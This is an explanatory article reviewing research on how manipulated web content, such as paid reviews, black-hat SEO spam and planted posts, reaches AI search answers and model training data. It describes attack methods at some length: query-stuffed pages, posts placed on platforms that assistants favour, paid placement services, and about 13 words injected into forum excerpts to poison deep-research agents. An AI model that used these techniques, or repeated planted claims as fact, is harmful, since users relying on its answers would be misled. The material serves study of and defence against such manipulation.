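# How AI systems inherit and amplify manipulated search results

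## What are these loops, and how do search results reach an AI system?

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity often search the web before they answer a question, and their developers also train the models on large collections of web pages. Anyone who can push a page up the search results therefore has some influence over what these systems tell their users. That influence can outlast the original page. When people publish AI answers as new web pages, later searches can find them, so a manipulation that began with one page may reach later AI answers through several others.

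Suppose the maker of an air purifier called the Halden 3 pays for a review on a small website. The review ranks the Halden first among purifiers for nurseries and falsely claims that an independent laboratory found it the quietest on the market. A parent asks an AI search service (one that searches the web and writes a single answer with citations) which nursery purifier is quietest. Few pages address that exact question, so the service retrieves the planted review and repeats the laboratory claim in its answer. Three writers of shopping guides ask the same service similar questions and publish articles based on its answers, without mentioning the original review. When another parent asks six months later, the service finds three articles that agree and cites them all, so the false claim looks like a consensus. By then the manufacturer could delete its review and lose little, because the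 service can cite the articles instead.

### From web page to search result

A search engine crawls the web by following links from page to page and copying what it finds. It then builds an index of those copies. *When Search Engine Services meet Large Language Models* (Xiong, Bian and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is usually an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each term, much like the index of a book. When a query arrives, the engine looks up candidate pages and ranks them, which it can do in several ways.

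Keyword matching scores a page by the words it shares with the query. BM25, the best-known formula, gives rare words more weight than common ones, corrects for page length, and counts each repetition of a word less than the one before.

Embedding-based retrieval compares meanings instead. A neural network turns the query and every page into lists of numbers, and the engine picks the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Google's version, RankEmbed, is very fast and does well on common queries but can do poorly on rare ones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes that became an exhibit in the antitrust case over Google Search.

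Link signals count a link to a page as a vote for it. PageRank, one of Google's original signals and still part of its quality scores, gives more weight to links from pages that many other pages link to.

Google combines more than 100 such signals, and people have long tried to game them. Nayak recalled that when Google judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it, advertisers filled large sites, known as content farms, with useless pages designed to appear in search results and show ads. Google's engineers had to develop new signals in response.

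Search engine optimisation (SEO) means shaping web pages so that search engines rank them higher. Much of it is harmless, and Google publishes advice on it. Black-hat SEO breaks the search engines' rules. The techniques described in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) include link farms (networks of sites that exist to link to each other), keyword stuffing (cramming a page with search terms) and cloaking (showing the search engine's crawler one page and human visitors another).

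Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of shaping or placing web content so that AI systems cite or repeat it in their answers. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in a 2024 paper, which measured a source's visibility by factors such as how many words of the answer it supplied and how early they appeared. Chen and Chen (2025) recount in *Generative Engine Optimization* that edits such as adding quotations, statistics and citations raised visibility by up to 40%, with especially strong gains for low-ranked websites. Whether these methods work on today's products is disputed. In its guide for website owners, Google says many suggested GEO "hacks" are ineffective in its search, and warns that producing pages for every variant of a question, mainly to manipulate AI answers, violates its spam policy. Google has an interest in taking this position, and the guide offers no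 measurements.

Search results are easiest to manipulate in a data void, a search topic with so few reliable pages that a few new pages can dominate the results. The term comes from the work of Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd. The question about quiet nursery purifiers falls into such a void, unlike a question about the best-selling phone of the year.

### From search result to AI answer

Chen and colleagues at Fudan examined ten AI search products, five commercial and five open-source, and derived a common sequence of steps. The system first works out what the user wants and whether it needs to search the web. It then rewrites the question as one or more search queries, which eight of the ten products clearly do. Google calls its version query fan-out. In its example, a user wants to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might search separately for the best herbicides, ways to remove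 weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. A manipulator therefore has to rank for queries that no human typed. These are harder to guess, but there are more of them, and one may fall into a data void even when the user's own question does not.

The system then sends its queries to a search engine or its own index and receives candidate pages. A ranker, which orders documents by estimated relevance, scores these pages again and filters them. Finally, the language model receives the remaining text with the question and writes the answer, usually with citations. This is an example of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the general method of generating an answer from documents fetched at the time of the question.

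The influence of ordinary search ranking varies by product. AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its results, are built on the old retrieval and ranking system, according to a Google engineer paraphrased in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*. The Gemini app can use a lighter system, FastSearch, which relies on RankEmbed. FastSearch retrieves fewer documents than the full search and is faster but lower in quality, according to the antitrust ruling as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google FastSearch Is Faster Than Google Search*. Many other AI companies query a search engine through its programming interface (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Web search in Latin America*), so a page's rank can carry over even when the AI company has no search engine of its own.

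Some AI systems often answer without searching. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, sent 4,706 queries to five AI search systems. Perplexity's Sonar consulted an average of 14 pages per query and AI Overviews 9, while GPT-4o, which could choose whether to search, averaged fewer than one. GPT-4o correctly named the capitals of 249 countries and territories without searching, but it also reported that the boxer Ricky Hatton was alive after he had died. When a system doesn't search, current search rankings can't affect its answer, but it relies more on its training data.

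### Four routes from rankings to AI systems

In the purifier example, the planted text reaches the model through retrieval at answer time. It becomes part of the model's input for one answer but does not change the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. If the search engine demotes the page, the next answer can be free of the planted text. Until then, the system may fetch the same page for every user who asks.

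Training on crawled pages changes a model's weights. According to Google's guide, the generative models in Google's search learn patterns from publicly accessible, crawlable content. Search rankings affect this training if developers use them to choose which pages to include. Xiong and colleagues recommend training on highly ranked documents, but their paper is a research agenda and doesn't document what companies do. A model can repeat a claim it learned this way without running a search, and deleting the page doesn't remove the claim from the model. Planting documents to get claims into a model this way is a form of data poisoning.

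The training of rankers opens another route. PPC Land, reporting on the September 2025 ruling in the Google case, lists search logs and human quality raters' scores among the data behind Google's ranking systems. Language models can also supply relevance labels, as Xiong and colleagues describe, and a labelling model that favours machine-written text (source bias) could pass that bias on to the ranker. This training changes the ranker's weights, not the answering model's, but it affects every answer for which that ranker selects the pages.

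Click data can form a small loop inside the search engine, without any chatbot. Nayak described an early signal that compared how often Google showed a link with how often users clicked it. The measure was biased by position, because a reasonable link in first place could score better than an equally good one in second. The unmodified signal would have reinforced the existing order, and a Google engineer devised a version that accounts for position. The exhibit from the U.S. Department of Justice also records that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, partly because outsiders can easily manipulate them.

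Developers can also train a model as an agent that uses a search tool. The model issues queries, reads the results, answers, and receives a reward when the answer is right. These rewards change its weights, which affects which results it later opens and relies on. Manipulated rankings could in principle distort this behavior. But when a planted page leads to a wrong answer and the developer knows the right one, the model receives no reward, which counteracts the distortion.

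### How AI search picks its sources

Measurements suggest that AI search draws only partly on the first page of ordinary results, so controlling that page does not guarantee control of the answer. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini in December 2025. For each query that drew sources from all three, they divided the number of sources that two systems had in common by the number that either returned. The average was 0.18 between Google's list and AI Overviews, and 0.16 between the list and Gemini. Two runs of the same Google search scored 0.78, so random variation does not explain the gap. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the domains behind AI Overviews lay outside the top ten ordinary results, and 27% outside the top hundred.

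These numbers are easy to overinterpret, because two search engines can differ this much without any AI answer involved. In a sample of 100 queries, Google's list had even less in common with Bing's than with those of Google's own AI products. The result also depends on what is counted. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pooled the citations from 11,000 queries and found that AI Overviews and Google's list shared 68% of their hundred most-cited domains. The two seem to draw on much the same large sites overall but choose different pages for a given question. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search, the overlap was only 25%.

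The kinds of source differ as well. Grossman and colleagues found that the top source came from one of the thousand most popular domains for 52.7% of queries in Google Search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Both AI products were also less likely to cite government and educational institutions, but not significantly more likely to cite sites with problems such as security threats. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto comparison, found that AI search favours independent media and review outlets over social platforms. On 300 consumer-electronics queries, Claude 4.5 Sonnet took 65% of its sources from such outlets and 1% from social platforms, compared with 41% and 34% for Google. In a separate set of electronics queries, the AI systems cited newer pages, with median ages of 62 to 90 days compared with 130 for Google, although the researchers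 could date only about 60% of Google's pages. The maker of the Halden 3 would do better with a fresh review on a third-party site than with a campaign of forum posts.

For news, by contrast, language models mostly drew on a narrower set of outlets than search engines did. Kerche and colleagues found this when they asked four models and three search engines about 1,901 events in nine Latin American countries. The exception was Grok, which drew on a wider range of outlets than the search engines when questions were in the local language. All of these comparisons tested systems as they were in 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since been released, so the direction of the differences is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

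A fetched page tends to change the answer more when the model has little knowledge of the subject. Chen and colleagues at Toronto had GPT-4o rank products and firms with the help of search snippets, and then swapped two names throughout the snippets. Entries moved by an average of 2.60 places for well-known subjects such as family SUVs, and 4.63 for obscure ones such as family law firms in Toronto. Just shuffling the order of the snippets moved the obscure entries by 4.15 places. The experiment used only one model, and an old one, but the reasoning is general. In a data void, few pages compete with the planted one, and the model has little knowledge of its own to weigh against it.

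An AI system also selects among its sources when it writes the answer. Huang and colleagues found that Wikipedia's influence on the summaries exceeded its share of the citations, while the influence of social media and forums fell up to 22 percentage points below theirs. The tone also changes, with GPT-4o-mini using 40% less tentative language ("maybe", "perhaps") when it had web search than when it did not. This finding compares answers with other answers rather than with the source pages, so it does not prove that summaries remove doubts the sources expressed. Still, a writer who copies from such an answer will see fewer warnings that a claim is uncertain.

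### Inheriting a manipulation and amplifying it

An AI system inherits a manipulation when a false or planted page shapes one of its answers. Grossman and colleagues found an accidental case. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview declared Paul the winner. It cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account claimed that he had won. The error didn't require anyone to republish the claim, and it could disappear as soon as real reports of the match appeared.

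Amplification requires rounds. The answer has to leave something behind on the web, and the next round of answers has to carry the claim further than the last, to more questions or with more apparent support. (Model collapse, the loss of diversity and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on model output, also proceeds in rounds, but it needs no manipulator.) A complete loop, whether or not it amplifies anything, has four links:

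1. Entry: a manipulated page gets into the search results or the training data that an AI system receives.
2. Repetition: the system's answer repeats the page's claim.
3. Republication: someone publishes that answer, or text derived from it, as new web pages.
4. Return: the new pages shape later AI answers or later models.

Two audits show that machine-written pages get back into AI answers. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and a detection tool classed about 16% of the unique sources they cited as machine-written. *User First Intelligence* (2026) lists another audit, by Kakimov and colleagues, in which AI Overviews cited machine-written documents more often than human ones, even after the researchers allowed for retrieval rank. But a machine-written page may be accurate,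 and its author may never have consulted an AI search service, so neither audit establishes that a manipulated claim passed from an AI answer to a web page and back into an AI answer.

It is also easy to confuse a claim that returns through a loop with one that enters again from its original source. As long as the purifier company's review stays online, a later answer that repeats the laboratory claim may have drawn on the review again. The case for a loop is much stronger if the later answer cites the shopping guides, the guides' text can be traced to the earlier answer, and the claim still appears after the review is gone.

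## Do AI search engines filter out conventional search spam?

A manipulated page has to reach a model before it can start a loop. Spammers have decades of practice at getting pages into search results, but their usual tricks seem to work badly on AI search. Sites that reached Google's results through link farms, cloaking and similar methods seldom appear in AI answers. It is less clear that the AI systems filter them out, because a page can be absent for reasons unrelated to spam. On everyday queries, AI search cites dangerous sites about as often as Google and Bing do, and paid articles about ordinary products get through more easily.

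### A thousand spam sites, nine AI systems

The most direct test comes from Chen and colleagues at Fudan University, who built a benchmark called SEO-Bench from spam that had already ranked on Google. They ran 11,800 search terms on Google, 2,499 for illegal goods and services and 9,301 trending terms from Google Trends, and saved the top 50 results for each. They then used automatic classifiers to look for five kinds of black-hat SEO, which produced 1,602 pairs of a search term and a spam site that ranked for it. The benchmark contains 1,000 of these pairs, 200 for each kind of black-hat SEO.

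The sites that used cloaking, semantic confusion and redirection came from the illegal terms, while those that used keyword stuffing and link farms came from the trending terms. Semantic confusion mixes an illicit promotion into copied legitimate text so that the page looks harmless to a filter. Redirection exploits a weakness in a reputable site to forward its visitors elsewhere.

The researchers then sent each query three times to nine systems. Four were commercial (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and the smaller Komo) and five were open-source (Open WebUI, Khoj, Storm, Perplexica and GPT Researcher). They left out Google's AI Overviews because its availability was limited and unstable. For each phase of the process, they calculated the share of spam sites that dropped out, counting only sites that had reached that phase.

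| Phase | The system blocks a site if | Average blocking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | it does not search the web at all | 15.7% |
| Retrieval | it searches, but the site is not among the pages it retrieves | 98.2% |
| Summarising | it retrieves the site but does not cite it | 85.2% |

Together these rates give the paper's headline figure of 99.78%. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 843 lead to a web search, 15 of those searches retrieve the spam site, and two answers cite it.

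### Why the sites dropped out

Much of the blocking in the first phase was accidental. ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the queries. It refused about three in ten of these on safety grounds and treated the rest as statements that needed no search. A bare search term, without a verb or a question mark, doesn't look much like a question. Gemini skipped the search for 16.3% of queries, mostly because it refused them. Neither reason would protect the parent who wants to know which nursery purifier is quietest, since that question is harmless and plainly calls for a search.

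When a system does search, it usually rewrites the query first. Chen and colleagues entered rewritten queries from five systems into Google, and in 98.16% of cases the original spam site no longer appeared. Small changes were often enough to remove it. They measured the changes by edit distance, from 0 for identical wording to 1 for completely different wording. The spam site still appeared for 9.5% of rewritten queries with a distance of 0.1 or less, but for only 0.5% of those with a distance above 0.5. Many of these sites apparently rank for one specific wording and little else.

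The paper reports no control in which the researchers entered the original queries a second time. Some of the sites might have been missing for the original wording too, because spam sites come and go and the researchers reported all 1,602 to Google at some point. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a site that has left Google's index is missing whether the edit is small or large. The drop from 9.5% to 0.5% therefore suggests that the wording also matters.

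The choice of sources also affects retrieval. Most of the systems favoured well-known domains, and ChatGPT's share of links to them was nearly 50% higher than Google's. The open-source programs get their results from outside search services, which the researchers credit with supplying better sources. But over 60% of the links from Khoj and Perplexica were unreliable because the models had hallucinated web addresses, and inventing links improves a system's score on a test of whether it retrieves spam.

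The last phase offers better evidence of filtering. For the illegal queries, Chen and colleagues counted every illicit site in the results, including those outside the benchmark. The share of illicit links fell by an average of 75.3% from the pages a system retrieved to the pages it cited. On Open WebUI, it fell from 11% to 0.2%. These are shares of all links, so the systems can't have achieved this simply by citing fewer pages. The researchers think the models avoid harmful material and also leave out pages that fit the query poorly, which removes spam hidden in unrelated text.

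### How much of the 99.78% is filtering?

The same count shows that some illicit sites still got through. Open WebUI kept out 96% of the benchmark's sites at retrieval, yet 11% of the links it retrieved for illegal queries led to illicit sites. ChatGPT never cited a benchmark site, but the classifier marked 2% of its references for illegal queries as illicit, though some of those marks may be wrong. Other spam often seems to have replaced the benchmark sites that were filtered out.

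This is to be expected, because the researchers chose each site for ranking in Google's top 50 for one exact query. A system that uses another query or another index will miss many of those sites even if it has no spam filter. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search systems with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. Only 38% of the domains appeared in both groups, and an AI answer cited 4.3 links on average, compared with 10.3 on a page of ordinary results.

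Ordinary turnover alone could produce a high "blocking rate." As a rough calculation, suppose an AI answer cites four pages and two in five of them come from Google's top 50. An average page in that top 50 then has about a 3% chance of being cited, so a benchmark made entirely of harmless pages would show a blocking rate of about 97%. The systems cited even fewer of the spam sites, about 0.2%. But those sites may also have ranked low in the top 50, and Zhang and colleagues found that the domains AI search shares with Google and Bing are most often the ones in first place. Separating filtering from ordinary turnover would require tracking harmless pages from the same positions in the same results, and Chen and colleagues report no such comparison.

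The headline figure has smaller problems as well. It multiplies averages taken across all the systems, which hides the weakest ones. Multiplying Komo's own rates gives a citation in about 1.6% of attempts, or 4.5% for semantic confusion. Some of the averages rest on very few cases: Storm retrieved just 0.2% of the spam sites, so its summarising rate of 50% comes from a handful of pages. The labels are imperfect too. When the researchers checked samples by hand, 99% of the sites that their classifier had marked as redirection really used it, but only 77% of those marked as semantic confusion did. Since semantic confusion was also among the kinds that got through most, part of the "successful spam" may have been legitimate pages. (The paper also says it drew on over 500 million websites, which can't be right, because 11,800 queries with 50 results each yield at most 590,000.)

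The test used gpt-4o-mini and gemini-1.5, 2024 models that their developers have since replaced several times. Newer models may be better at recognising spam. But if they also search more often, they lose the accidental protection that made ChatGPT look so strong.

A more basic limitation is the kind of spam tested. Three of the five kinds, 600 sites in all, came from searches for illegal goods and services, and a model can easily identify an unlicensed pharmacy as a bad source. The false review of the Halden 3 contains nothing illegal and answers the parent's question directly. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an AI agent's responses with and without search on obscure questions without a settled answer, for which searches often return low-quality pages. Unreliable results shifted the agent's responses in unsafe directions, and the model did not reliably ignore or correct those results.

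### Pages designed for AI search

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested spam adapted to AI search. They put up 450 websites, each promoting a different brand of the same type of product. Fifty were plain pages written by gpt-4o-mini and fifty used semantic confusion. The other 350 tested seven new strategies based on the researchers' observations of how AI search works. The researchers asked each system ten times for product recommendations. ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open the sites, which left seven systems.

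The two strategies that did best overall were segmented text, meaning shorter paragraphs, and rewritten-query stuffing, which fills a page with the queries a system is likely to generate from a user's question. On GPT Researcher, pages with segmented text made up 59% of the test sites in the final answers, and stuffed pages made up 24%. But segmented text did worse than the plain pages on Storm, and stuffing did worse than the plain pages on Perplexica.

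Each of these percentages is a strategy's share of all the successful attacks on a system, although the table's title includes the phrase "success rate". The rows therefore add up to about 100%, except for a row of zeros for Open WebUI, whose final answers apparently included none of the test sites. If a system recommended only four test sites and two of them had segmented text, the table would show 50% for that strategy. Perplexity's figures for its final answers are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from as few as eight appearances. Because each strategy had 50 sites, the shares can be used to compare strategies, but not to tell how often any of them works.

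The researchers also told each system to search only within their own domain and to recommend only what it found there. They did this partly to avoid polluting real search results, but the test pages therefore never had to compete with genuine ones. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) similarly criticises much GEO research for assuming that an edited page is still in the model's input, without checking whether a search would retrieve it. Chen and colleagues' pages at least had to be retrieved, and they competed with each other. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) points out that an earlier evaluation of text edits covered only cases where a single website owner used them.

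One result from this experiment is better evidence about filtering than the large benchmark. Semantic confusion, the only conventional spam technique among the nine kinds of page, accounted for at most 3.5% of retrieved test pages on any system and for none on four of the seven. Plain pages made up a larger share on six systems and an equally low share on the seventh. All the pages were on the same domain and faced the same queries, so a difference in indexes can't explain the gap. The cause is probably relevance, since the semantic confusion pages were news articles with a promotion inserted, which are a poor match for someone who wants a product recommendation. Filtering by relevance doesn't stop a planted review, which is about exactly the product the user is asking for.

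### Malicious links in AI answers

A study that started from malicious sites found far more of them in AI answers. In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected phishing, malware and scam sites from three threat databases, checked them by hand and sampled 100. They had GPT-4o describe each site in five keywords, then entered the keywords into seven AI search products, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Grok. By the counts in their table, a malicious site appeared somewhere in 337 of the 700 responses. The answer itself cited one in 237 responses, and 68 of those also included a warning or pointed to the legitimate site.

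This result is hard to compare directly with the 99.78% because the two studies counted different things. Chen and colleagues followed one particular site per query, while Luo and colleagues counted any malicious site that turned up. Luo and colleagues also took their keywords from the malicious pages, which made those pages good matches. In both studies, the final step filtered unevenly. ChatGPT retrieved about three malicious links per query but cited only 13% of them in its answers, whereas Perplexity Pro cited 71%.

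Phrasing also affected the results here. When Luo and colleagues turned the keywords into natural questions, the number of ChatGPT responses without any malicious site rose from 39 to 60 out of 100. For Kimi, a Chinese assistant, it fell from 54 to 40. The researchers suspect that Kimi's safety training is weaker for English questions that only hint at a forbidden subject.

They also tested whether AI search could tell an official website from an impostor. They built a site about an invented subject and, about three weeks later, a second site that claimed to be the official one and called the first untrustworthy. They used no search engine optimisation for either. They ran Perplexity with eight different models, and it identified the impostor as the authentic source every time and attached warnings to the original. Only two of the models took the original's content into account. The invented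 subject was a deliberate data void, so nothing else on the web could contradict the impostor.

Luo's keywords and Chen's benchmark can't show how often ordinary users run into such links. Zhang and colleagues come closer by using trending terms and related questions from the summer of 2025. They checked the cited domains with VirusTotal, which pools verdicts from 97 security vendors, and called a domain malicious if at least two vendors had flagged it. The share of malicious domains was 0.23% to 0.34% in the six AI search systems, 0.23% in Google and 0.42% in Bing. When two engines returned malicious domains for the same query, the domains were usually much the same. If AI search had a strong spam filter of its own, its rates would probably be lower and the overlap smaller. However, security vendors flag malware and phishing, so these figures leave out false reviews and other misleading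 but technically harmless pages.

Newer evidence on AI Overviews, which Chen and colleagues left out, is mixed. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. The domains that AI Overviews cited were more credible on average than those on the first page of results, even though 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on that page. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared the two kinds of sources for 3,103 medical questions and found that ordinary results scored slightly higher on four of six quality measures, such as whether a page discloses who is behind it. Domain scores are also a poor guide to manipulation, because a planted article on a respectable site gets the site's score.

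Paid articles for ordinary products are a better test of current systems. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor and used them to trace the network of accounts behind such services. They identified 466,357 probable paid articles on three Chinese publishing platforms. Among the articles for lesser-known brands, 96% promoted ordinary goods and services. In earlier measurements of Chinese search spam, ordinary goods and services made up at most a fifth, and most of the rest was gambling, counterfeits and unlicensed pharmacies. The refusals and safety training that helped in SEO-Bench rarely apply to ordinary products. The vendor also doesn't need a link farm, because it posts on public platforms that AI systems already retrieve from.

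In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine AI assistants nine of the questions that the network targets, such as which brand to buy in a given category. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Including copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2%, and including every page that named the promoted brand raised it to 20%, though this last figure includes genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant Wenxin had the highest shares on the three counts, at 18%, 22% and 38%, while ChatGPT had 0%, 0% and 16%. The shares for shopping questions in general are probably lower, because the network was trying to influence these nine.

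The assistants repeated some of the network's claims. One campaign published 1,185 articles about a bicycle brand, many of which ranked it as the "king" of road bikes. Wenxin and Gemini both repeated the title. Google's AI Overviews gave the title to an established rival and attributed the brand's claim to commercial promotion. However, brands with more paid articles did not appear in more answers, and a citation doesn't prove that an article changed the answer.

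## How little published content does it take to change an AI answer?

Researchers needed only a few posts, and sometimes just one, to get AI search to mention an invented subject within days. Publishing a claim that exists nowhere else is the clearest way to tell whether an article changed an AI answer. The posts worked best on sites that the AI systems already cited and when few other pages covered the subject. Similar posts rarely changed answers about subjects that people were already discussing.

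### Popular sources that anyone can post on

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, first identified which sites AI search relies on. In March 2026 they put 120 questions about products, technical details, news and opinions to ten services, six of them Chinese. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

A small number of domains received many of the citations, though how many varied widely between services. Baidu's assistant Wenxin gave 70.8% of its citations to its top 20 domains, while DeepSeek gave 20.5% to its own top 20. Reddit was the most cited domain in Google's AI search and in Grok, YouTube in Perplexity, and Wikipedia in ChatGPT. Some Chinese services cited their owners' sites heavily. Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's domains, nearly 14 times the share those domains received from the other services.

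On average, 8.2 of each service's ten most-cited domains were open to posts from the public. The researchers tested 22 publishing platforms by trying to register three accounts on each and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. They rated the barriers to both registration and posting as low or medium on 15 of the 22 platforms. On 18 of them, posts went up within minutes or without any visible review. Reddit was harder because new users need votes before they can post freely and moderators delete many posts. Toutiao, a Chinese news platform, required at least 1,000 followers.

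The preference for well-known domains that helped keep out SEO-Bench's spam sites offers no protection against false articles on these platforms.

### An invented protocol, an invented keyboard and a real debate

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles on nine platforms that the AI services favoured. Each platform carried one article on each of three topics: an invented engineering concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and an invented ergonomic keyboard. Each article contained made-up names and figures that the researchers could recognise later, such as a 94.7% reduction in fuel-tank cavitation. They checked beforehand that these details did not appear in AI answers or web searches, then questioned all ten services every day for a week.

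| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers that cited one | Answers with a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Debate about junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The percentages in the table make planting look easier than it was. They exclude services that never cited an article on the topic and, for the other services, any answers given before the first citation. Of all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% contained a planted detail. If each topic accounted for a third of the answers, planted details appeared in about 20% of answers on the engineering concept and around 1% on each of the other two topics.

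Existing pages can keep a planted claim out of an answer either by being retrieved in its place or, when the system retrieves both, by giving the model better material to write from. Both seem to have happened in the debate about programmers, where only three services cited the articles and even those rarely used the made-up statistics. The keyboard articles mostly failed at the writing stage. After the first citation, 31 answers cited one of them, but only four contained a planted detail.

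The keyboard and the protocol were both fictitious, so an unknown name was evidently not enough. The likely reason is the type of question. The researchers asked whether the keyboard suited a certain use, how it compared with others and whether to buy it. The web has plenty of material about ergonomic keyboards, while a question about the Cactus Gravity Protocol has no other source. Liu and colleagues warn that they can't single out one cause because the topics differed in several ways.

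They then repeated the test with ten more invented topics and three posts for each. Planted details from nine of the ten topics appeared in answers, and 28.8% of all responses contained them. The three household products had the lowest rates. A smart door latch and a toy reached 17% and 18%, and a scented storage box reached zero, apparently because the services misread its name. The other seven topics, including a snack shop, a bookstore and a photography project, ranged from 24% to 56%. Three products are too few to be sure, but the results are consistent with the idea that shopping questions bring in more competition. DeepSeek cited none of the planted posts in either test.

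This suggests that a false claim about the Halden 3 would more easily reach a parent who asks about it by name than one who asks for the quietest nursery purifier. It also limits what the best results prove, because a manipulator who invents a term like "Cactus Gravity Protocol" also has to get people to hear of it and look it up.

### One well-placed article or forty badly placed ones

In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. For each of five little-visited travel destinations, they wrote two articles with the same structure and length but conflicting claims. They put one on a platform that AI services often cited and the other on a platform those services rarely or never cited. The article on the favoured platform appeared in answers first in all five cases.

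The researchers then added more articles on the less favoured platforms to see how many it took before an AI service cited one. In the best case it took 20. In the worst, they published 40 articles on a self-hosted WordPress site, and no service cited any of them within a week. These results do not show how many articles on one platform equal one on another, because the destination and the pair of platforms changed together. The WordPress articles also competed with an article on a favoured platform, so the test does not show how they would have done alone.

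Adding posts on a favoured platform increased citations, with diminishing returns. On Sohu, a Chinese portal, a single article was enough to earn 24 citations across the ten services, while 20 articles earned 128. Each number of articles was tested on a different invented topic, so some of the difference may come from the topics themselves.

Deleting the articles didn't immediately remove them from AI answers. Liu and colleagues took down the original 27 after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, still cited the deleted articles on the engineering concept throughout those four days. The services may have been using stored copies or outdated indexes, which would keep a planted claim available for a while even if nobody had republished it.

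### A $14 purchase

Manipulators can hire a company to do this work. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that advertised GEO services, with entry prices in the English-language market from $29 to $2,500 a month. They then bought the cheapest option from a Chinese vendor for $14. They posed as researchers who wanted more attention for a recent publication and asked the vendor to promote PedoSAT, an imaging method they had made up.

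Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms, from accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts on Sohu and repeated planted details from it.

This is one purchase on one topic, with a confirmed effect on one AI service. The vendor's task was also especially easy because nobody else had written about PedoSAT. A client with a real product would face competitors, some of whom may also be paying for articles.

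### Thirteen words on a page that agents already read

A manipulator can also add a sentence to someone else's page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Deep-research agents run many searches for one question and then write a long report with citations. The agents often retrieved the same pages for different questions on a topic, so one bad page could still affect many reports despite all that searching. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions that compared products.

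The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, all using GPT-4o-mini and Google results. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from platforms such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, where users supply the content. For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that had appeared most often. They then ran the questions again, and whenever that page appeared in the results, their software added about 13 words to the search engine's excerpt. The added text recommended a product or business that does not exist, and it was never posted online.

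| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports that named the invented product, all runs | Same, only runs that retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cited the planted text. According to the detailed results, that range excludes runs in which the page didn't come up. A manipulator would care more about the share of all reports, which was 22–37%.

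In another test, the researchers altered three pages per topic and had the agents read whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, yet 18% to 31% of all reports named the invented product.

The topic affected whether agents found the planted text and whether they used it. For weight-loss supplements, no agent retrieved a chosen page, because hardly any user-written page came up repeatedly. An invented cryptocurrency reached the agents but appeared in at most 30% of the reports that could have included it. An invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of such reports, depending on the agent. The researchers suspect that the model was less likely to accept claims about an unknown cryptocurrency.

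After an early version of the paper received press coverage, moderators of supplement communities on Reddit reported that people were already trying such attacks. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech then tested 460 questions based on posts in these communities, mostly about compounds with little reliable evidence. Co-STORM retrieved the altered text for 21.5% of the questions, and 10% of the reports named a compound that does not exist.

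A real attack would be harder than the simulation in some respects. The comment would have to survive moderation and get into Google's index. In the 13-word version, it would also have to appear in an excerpt that is normally about 25 words long. The researchers chose their target pages from records of the agents' own searches, which outsiders can't see for commercial products. They did not attack any commercial agents, which differ in how much they rely on users' posts. Such posts supplied 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but only three citations in 176 reports by OpenAI's agent.

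### Votes decide which comments Reddit's AI picks

A new comment at the bottom of an old Reddit thread is unlikely to be selected by Reddit Answers, the platform's AI search, which writes answers from users' posts and comments. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited the system by submitting 10,000 questions three times each and comparing the comments it selected with others in the same threads.

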